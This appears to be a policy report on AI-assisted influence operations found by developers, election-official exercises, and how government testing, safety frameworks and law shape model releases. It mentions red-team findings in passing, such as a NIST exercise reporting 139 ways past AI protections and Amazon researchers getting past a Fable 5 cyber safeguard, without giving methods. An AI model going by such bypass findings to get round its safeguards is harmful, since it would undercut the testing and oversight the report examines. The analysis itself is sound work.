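An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or a political outcome by people who hide who they are or what they want. AI developers publish reports on the operations they find among their own users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes nine. It rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for material that stays within one community on one platform, to six. Five of the nine show the range:

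| Target | What the operators used Claude for | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, before the 2027 election | Batches of 50 posts written to look like the views of ordinary citizens | Category one, with no real audience found |
| Malaysia | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts and target voters in all 222 constituencies | Category two, on several platforms but without reaching real communities |
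| Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories, meant for livestreams to rural party supporters | Category three, with matching videos on many channels |
| Central African Republic | Scripts and posts for a pro-Russian radio station | Category four, with daily broadcasts and coverage in local news outlets |
| Moldova, before the September 2025 election | Russian-language articles for state media | Not rated, though one matching post had about 2,000 views |

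In the Moldovan case, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's channel on the messaging service Telegram and on RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Other outlets then repeated them, which made it look as if several newsrooms had confirmed the same story. The former editor also spread false and defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu.

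Anthropic's introduction says that Russian state media "produced" the fabricated claims, while its case study says that the editor "amplified" them. The case study's wording fits better with HotNews.ro's *Anthropic*, a Romanian follow-up, which describes the work as translating material already in circulation. HotNews.ro found examples of the channel relaying attacks by real opposition politicians. Officials often had no forgery to expose, and an ordinary journalist might also ask a chatbot to translate a politician's insult. The channel had almost 9,000 followers, and a typical negative post about Sandu or her party reached about 2,000 readers.

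OpenAI's findings are similar. In one case from its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), users invented American and Chinese immigrant personas, wrote posts for them and asked for code to automate logins. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use several models. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told KERO, a Californian television station, that operators were using new tools to do the same work as before.

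### The common case and the dramatic one

Most of the operations in the developers' reports depend on volume, false identities and borrowed credibility. The Commission's test was fairly close to this, since it included networks of fake accounts. Arizona's exercise concentrated on sudden, convincing forgeries, which are rare in those reports.

But the reports probably understate how common forgeries are. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, which does not generate images, and someone who wanted to clone an official's voice would use other software. Anthropic also chose notable cases rather than a representative sample. In January 2024, about five weeks after Arizona's exercise, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a forged call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

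County officials are right to practise for dramatic cases such as a false instruction on election day, because they are the people who can correct it and they have little time to do so. They can do little about a thousand fake accounts on X, which only the platform can remove. Slower operations like that need a different exercise, perhaps spread over several weeks, in which platforms and AI developers have to piece together small clues. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI, and the one in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. Developers can sometimes spot an operation before it publishes anything, yet neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed among the companies in the German test.

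### Can an exercise produce a measurable result?

The organisers of these exercises record some findings, though a sceptic could say that the exercises produce no data and that the organiser can always declare success. CISA's exercise services for local officials included an after-action report (CISA, 2023). The Commission's participants identified gaps, and the Bipartisan Policy Center lists a recommended response to each scenario. For example, it advises officials who discover a real counting error to investigate before making a statement they might have to withdraw. A county can check a year later whether it has made the fixes on such a list.

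A list of repairs is useful but does not measure how well anyone performed. The Brennan Center's case study gives no times or counts for Arizona's teams, and their results would be hard to compare anyway because the attacks each team faced depended on what it had bought. The Commission and the Bundesnetzagentur published no figures either.

Organisers could easily collect better figures. Suppose a false message about a polling place goes out at 4 p.m. in an exercise. The county hears of it at 4.20, confirms at 4.35 that it is false, and publishes a correction at 5.30. The response takes 90 minutes, including 55 spent writing and approving the correction. The county could approve a standard text in advance, repeat the exercise and see whether the time falls. Organisers could also count how many genuine messages the staff wrongly rejected.

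Even these figures would probably make the participants look better prepared than they are. In Mesa, state officials and police were in the same building as the county teams, and nobody had a real election to run. Some employers send their staff harmless phishing emails without warning to see who clicks. A state could similarly send a county a fake instruction some months after an exercise, well away from any election, to see whether it still calls back to check.

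## How do test results affect whether a model is released?

Exercises with election officials prepare them for models that are already on the market. A test before launch can still lead to changes in the model, its safeguards or the launch date, but the developer usually decides what to change, if anything. Britain, the United States and the EU's AI Act don't require government approval before a company releases a model.

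### From access to launch

Government testers first need an agreement with the developer. CAISI made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta, in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI plan.

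The agreements cover tests before and after release and allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. These arrangements should help with chemical weapons, because some of the top experts work for defence agencies and cannot discuss everything they know on a company's computers.

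| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | The two sides settle what testers may see and who may know the results | Both, and either can refuse |
| Test window | Testers receive a model, often an unfinished version | The developer chooses the version and the date |
| Private report | Testers describe the weaknesses they found | The testers |
| Fixes | The developer changes the safeguards or the product | The developer |
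| Retest | Testers attack the new version | Both, since the developer has to supply it |
| System card | The developer publishes a safety document, which may mention the tests | The developer, within any legal requirements |
| Launch | The public gets access | The developer, unless a government uses some other legal power |

The length of the test window limits which tests are possible. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for up to 30 days of voluntary government access before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

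Thirty days is long enough to run question sets and a round of red-teaming, but too short for a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, in which novices worked for eight weeks. AISI's work with OpenAI on GPT-5 also took longer, at about three months. The public launch may come some time after the release to trusted partners, which would give testers longer. But if testers find a weakness late, the developer would still have to choose between an imperfect fix and a missed launch date.

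The public may learn of a test only from the model's system card. Transformer points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the US centre found. Readers cannot tell from the cards whether the US centre found less or found things it could not disclose.

### What a threshold triggers

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy on how the company will handle severe risks. It usually centers on thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for extra protection. Specific thresholds are easier for outsiders to check. For example, if a swimming pool must have a second lifeguard when there are more than 50 swimmers, anyone can check whether it follows the rule. If the rule only required "adequate supervision" when the pool was "crowded", the manager would decide what those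 words meant.

OpenAI's framework has two levels for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches "High" if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing such a model. "Critical" covers, among other things, help that would let an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. At this level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides.

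In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in this category. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI then switched on the safeguards that go with that level. AISI was already testing those safeguards and found weaknesses that OpenAI fixed. The government's tests therefore affected how well the safeguards worked, but OpenAI itself decided that the model needed them.

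Anthropic calls its levels CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological. CB-1 covers models that could give people with a basic technical background significant help with known weapons. It requires filters that block dangerous answers, checks on who gets exemptions from those filters, and security to keep thieves from copying the model. CB-2 covers models that could help better-equipped teams build new weapons capable of far more damage than past catastrophes. Safeguards at that level have to withstand people who can spend months looking for a jailbreak.

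Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5 against both levels in September 2026. The company makes that assessment itself, and outside testers can only contribute evidence. Anthropic also partly controls how much they contribute, and that month it declined to submit its latest model to AISI.

Turning such a level into a test requires many more choices. In the Amazon study of attack plans, Gupta and colleagues found that developers' frameworks largely share three requirements: the user is not an expert, the model reliably helps that user produce and deploy a weapon, and it gives expert-level instruction that makes a material difference. The team had to define each term, for example by counting only scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. The team says the findings informed decisions about protections and deployment, but does not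 say what Amazon changed.

The study is a clearer public example of a chemical-weapons test informing a release decision than any government has provided. The team stated what it counted as "material", so others can dispute the definition.

Many frameworks are much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and many left unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision.

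Researchers at SaferAI, which campaigns for better risk management, gave these marks using a demanding standard for a young industry. The marks measure companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promises. But a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible demands can't fully explain the low marks.

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company can reasonably argue that holding back a model does little good when an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

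### Why persuasion has fewer thresholds

OpenAI's original 2023 framework also included persuasion. The company removed the category in April 2025, when it limited the framework to risks that meet a set of criteria. One criterion is severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with political manipulation through its rules for models and users, and by investigating misuse.

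Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this would be likely to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind said the change applied its research on how generative AI manipulates people.

OpenAI's position fits the evidence that influence campaigns can be detected mainly from how people use a model after its release. Withholding a model would also achieve little, since older models and models with public weights can write the same posts. But OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths and economic damage, and a corrupted election might not directly cause either.

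Google DeepMind's level covers the danger but is harder to test, because it requires severe harm as well as persuasion, and no trial has measured that harm. AISI's trials have already found that models out-persuade elite debaters in text conversations, which would be more than enough to reach a level based on persuasion alone. Google DeepMind could therefore accept all of AISI's results and still conclude that its models were below its level.

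Neither policy deals well with a popular chatbot that has a hidden political slant, because even a model with ordinary persuasive ability could have one. An outside test of how the released product answers political questions would address this better than a capability threshold.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the public or society as a whole. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI and Google have signed, so OpenAI must assess manipulation for the EU, although its own framework no longer covers it.

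Signatories send the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, and in most cases must use independent outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Of the bodies that test models for chemical weapons or manipulation risks, the Commission therefore has the clearest legal power to have a model removed after a bad result.

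American federal law has no equivalent. The June 2026 order tells agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government early access to those models. The order says that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

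The order does not mention chemical weapons or elections. A model that was very good at chemistry but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order's definition, although CAISSI could still test it under its separate agreement with the developer. Scale's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, is meant to help agencies judge a model's risk, according to FedScoop, but no score on it triggers any action under the order.

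The administration finished the voluntary framework in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking ability. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Later that month the administration announced an accord with leading AI companies, and the vice president praised its preference for cooperation over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep to the accord.

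Some states have gone further. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to disclose, with each new frontier model, how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require an audit. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical weapons but not election manipulation. A company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what would count as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks with few commitments, since these are harder to break. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 2027.

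A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor. Transformer notes that companies would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. An audit could still matter if customers, insurers or courts saw the results.

Britain has no statute on frontier models, and AISI cannot insist that a developer fix a model or delay its launch. Its advantage is access to decision-makers. AISI's Jade Leung, for example, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In Transformer's view, this access gives AISI's findings more influence within government than those of its US counterpart.

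Weak evaluation is common elsewhere too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, compared the public arrangements of 24 countries. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying what companies had done.

GAO's covert tests may add to the pressure for a federal law. Senator Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, has said one of its first hearings will examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure (MeriTalk, 2026). That subject would cover chemical weapons. It could also cover elections, since the federal government has classed election systems as critical infrastructure since 2017, but her announcement did not mention them.

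### Has a government test of either danger delayed a release?

No government test for chemical weapons or election interference is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a model's release. The nearest case is AISI's work on biological misuse in 2025, which led OpenAI to change its safeguards before it launched GPT-5. Those changes took time and might have delayed the launch, but neither OpenAI nor AISI has said that they did. AISI's large persuasion studies mostly used models that were already public, so they came too late to affect those models' release.

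In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability. The New York Times reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and that the institute released its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic may have seen some results earlier, but it has presented the decision as its own.

The clearest American delay also concerned hacking. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI introduced the models the next day, but only to a small group of vetted partners. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that this approach was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version had fallen below the company's Critical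 level for cyber risk, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI then set the public launch for 9 July, after further government tests. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* says that the Commerce Department had reportedly approved the launch but that the authorities had not confirmed this. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. But Tom's Hardware, citing unnamed sources, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned Altman to warn him not to release the model publicly without approval from government agencies.

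Both accounts may be accurate. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but a company is unlikely to ignore a warning from a minister whose department had forced a competitor's models off the market two weeks earlier. The delay began before the extra tests were finished, so the government's wish to test GPT-5.6 caused it. No agency has published a result that would have justified a longer wait.

On 12 June, three days after the competitor, Anthropic, launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the government's action as the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

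Fable 5 was suspended after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past one of its cyber safeguards. No government test caused the suspension. The government has not published its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes, so the only detailed explanation comes from the company it restricted. The US centre seems to have tested the model days before the suspension, but Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence on what happened.

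Government testers were more involved in the model's return. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic says the US centre tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. If the centre already thought the old safeguards were that strong, a requirement to consult it might have prevented the suspension.

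Anthropic argues that the episode shows the need for an agreed scale of how serious a jailbreak is. It proposes rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the criteria are sensible and would suit chemistry as well as hacking. Officials now have no published rule for deciding whether a red team's report justifies a phone call, a fix or a ban.

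Government tests may affect releases even though there is no public case of one doing so. If testers find a problem early enough, the company can fix it without delaying the launch, which both sides prefer. A company might also postpone a launch quietly and give another reason. But voters and customers have no way to know whether these tests have ever stopped a dangerous release.

### The exercise that NIST never published

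In October 2024, around 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST organised the exercise with Humane Intelligence, which runs such tests. The targets included Meta's Llama, a tool for making video avatars and a product meant to protect other AI systems. Participants used a NIST list of risks, which included disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional attachment to chatbots.

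The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, citing WIRED, reports that testers found 139 new ways to get past the AI systems' protections. Without a count of failed attempts, this number is little help in judging how safe the systems were. The exercise did not test for chemical weapons misuse, and it could not have affected the systems' release because they were already in use.

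The participants finished a report, but NIST never published it. People familiar with the matter said NIST held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said such studies had been very difficult to publish even under President Biden. One participant suspected that the new administration disliked diversity-related work, and another theory was that the government wanted to focus on weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the reason remains uncertain.

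Company representatives attended, so some developers could have fixed their products anyway. The larger loss was probably the findings about NIST's own method. Participants reportedly found some of the risk categories too vague to use, and other testers using the same list could have learned from that. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration called for more of this kind of red-teaming and told NIST to remove the term "misinformation" from its framework. Government testers looking for election falsehoods now have less official guidance than in 2024.

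### What should the public see?

There are good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. A published jailbreak may work on other companies' models even after one developer has fixed it. If a report detailed which chemistry answers were correct, an attacker would know which ones to trust. Secrecy also helps testers get access, since a company that expects an embarrassing headline may withhold its next model from them.

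These reasons apply much less to the result. An agency can say which model it tested, when, for what danger, with which safeguards on, and whether a later test confirmed the repair, without showing an attacker how to do anything. GAO, for example, withheld its prompts but published its main finding. Software researchers have long given companies a deadline, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before publishing it. For a chemical jailbreak, an agency could publish the result on schedule and keep the method secret for longer.

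Naming companies could make some of them less willing to cooperate. AISI's anonymous trend figures avoid this risk, and AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. That may be the best available choice for a body that depends on goodwill, but it would be a poor one for the European Commission, which doesn't need to protect its relationship with a developer in the same way.

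Requiring an agency to publish its results also protects the testers, because officials can't soften or ignore the results without others seeing. CAISSI has lacked that protection since the White House halted its reports in June. Congress began asking why in August, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The centre has no permanent leader, and the head of NIST is its acting director.

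Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says the administration plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The June order also has the National Security Agency consult both men on which models are powerful enough to count as covered. Supporters could say that the move addresses the centre's main weakness by bringing test results closer to people who can act on them. Critics told the Associated Press that the findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry.

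Both effects are possible, and outsiders could tell them apart only by comparing what the testers found with what officials then did. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argued that such consequential decisions should be explained publicly. For American tests, the findings, the voluntary framework and the threshold for a covered model are not currently public. Developers may see some of the assessments, but a chemist or an election official who thought the threshold was wrong would have no published information with which to challenge it.
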